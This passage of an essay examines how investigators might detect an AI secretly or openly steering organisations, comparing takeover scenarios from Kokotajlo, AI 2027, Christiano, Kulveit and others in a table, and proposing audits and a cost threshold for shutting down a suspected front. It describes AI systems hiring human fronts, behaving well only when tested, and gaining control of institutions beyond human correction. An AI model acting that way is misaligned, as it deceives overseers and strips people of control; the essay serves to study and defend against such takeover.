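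In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much more slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from getting organisations to use it, and expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If an AI's influence doubled every two years, it would take 13 years to grow from 1 per cent to the decisive level. Auditors and police would then have time to find most frauds of the kind in ACFE's survey, though perhaps not a case like Crypto AG.

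| Scenario | Traces it would leave | What could detect them | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: an AI behind a faction | Large computing bills, new money and support for one side of a debate | Payment analysis, cloud providers' records, detection of coordinated accounts | An AI that merely gives good advice to people who already agree with it |
| *AI 2027*: a misaligned AI inside its developer | Odd test results, internal logs and memos | Behavioural tests, the developer's records, whistleblowers | Nearly everything, for an outsider |
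| Christiano: many systems that seek influence | Small frauds and failures by automated firms | Accident reports, company records, behavioural tests | Systems that behave well whenever someone tests them |
| Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people | Falling wages as a share of income, more AI-written text in public life | Economic statistics, estimates of the AI share of whole collections of text | Whether people still make the important decisions |
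| Narayanan and Kapoor: slow adoption | Contracts, audits, complaints and accident reports | Ordinary inspections and company records | Fronts, which need only a few willing people |

Kokotajlo's faction is the scenario closest to the running example, and the one where tracing money would help most. If an AI cost $1 million a day, someone would have to pay $365 million a year. But if it ran on its developer's own computers, the cost might not stand out among the developer's other expenses.

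Evidence of linkage would help less with Christiano's scenario and hardly at all with the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because neither requires a single controller. An investigator who tested a thousand automated firms for common control might correctly find none, even as humans lost control to all of them together.

Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably expect delays when institutions such as hospitals and courts adopt AI openly, because these institutions are slow to change. Those delays wouldn't apply to the lobbying group, which doesn't need anyone to adopt AI. It needs a director who will follow the instructions in the morning message, and the AI could hire one in a week.

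### Influence that nobody hides

Suppose an electricity regulator buys an AI adviser through a public tender. It publishes the contract, labels the AI's reports and sends each recommendation to a human board for a decision. The board accepts nearly all of them because they are good. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to make similarly sensible policy recommendations early on, so that more people consult them.

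Someone who looked for a front would correctly find none, because the regulator has nothing to conceal and everyone knows software writes the reports. The only open questions are who really makes the decisions and whose aims they serve, and investigators can't answer either with bank records or a text detector.

The board's own records would be more useful. Suppose it overruled the AI in 20 of 200 cases in the first year and in none of 200 in the fourth. If members still had a one in ten chance of overruling it each time, the probability of 200 agreements would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the AI may just have become better at its job.

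An outside auditor could test whether a board still checks the recommendations it receives by secretly inserting a serious mistake into 20 of them a year and correcting each mistake before the decision took effect. If the board caught 18 of the mistakes in the first year and 4 in the fourth, its members would have largely stopped checking. This test requires no knowledge of the AI or its aims. But it works only for mistakes the auditor can recognise, and an AI could still steer the board on questions where nobody else knows the right answer.

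Even clear evidence that an AI was directing a firm might give a court no grounds to act, because a board may lawfully accept advice. Christiano notes that influence-seeking systems could bring about a "bloodless" revolution by legal means. The remedy would have to be political, such as a rule requiring the regulator to regularly decide some cases without the AI.

### A correct finding that comes too late

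Suppose investigators prove that an AI directs all four organisations, but by then the server company has come to host hospital records and the state pension system. Closing the company would interrupt hospital operations and leave pensioners without money, whether or not an AI was in charge.

Let *c* be the harm that closing the company would do and *B* the harm that closure would prevent if the company is a front. Because closure would now harm the public whether or not the company is a front, it is justified only if the probability that the company is a front is at least *c* / *B*. If *c* is a fifth of *B*, a probability of 20 per cent is enough. If hospitals come to depend on the company and *c* rises to nine-tenths of *B*, investigators need to be 90 per cent sure. Once *c* exceeds *B*, closure isn't justified even if they are certain. As with freezing accounts, people who fear a permanent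 loss of control will set *B* far higher, but the minister who has to sign the order may not share that fear.

In *AI 2027*, the committee faces a similar choice when it sees the evidence against Agent-4, because restricting the model could let a rival catch up. Crypto's customers faced a milder version of this choice. According to the Washington Post's investigation, many governments never got round to replacing their machines, even as newer encryption systems spread.

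Christiano describes a worse case, in which officials decide to act but can't. As armies, police forces and ministries become more automated, leaders may keep their formal authority but lose control of what these institutions do. A general might give an order and see it ignored, and any response might depend on the same automated systems, so better evidence would no longer help.

Preparation could lower the cost of acting while there is still time. The hospitals could keep copies of their records with a second supplier and work without the server company for one week a year. Christiano warns that reducing dependence on automated systems might be very expensive. But if these preparations cut *c* from 1.2 times *B* to 0.3 times *B*, a minister could justify closing the company at a probability of just over 30 per cent, when previously even conclusive proof would not have been enough.
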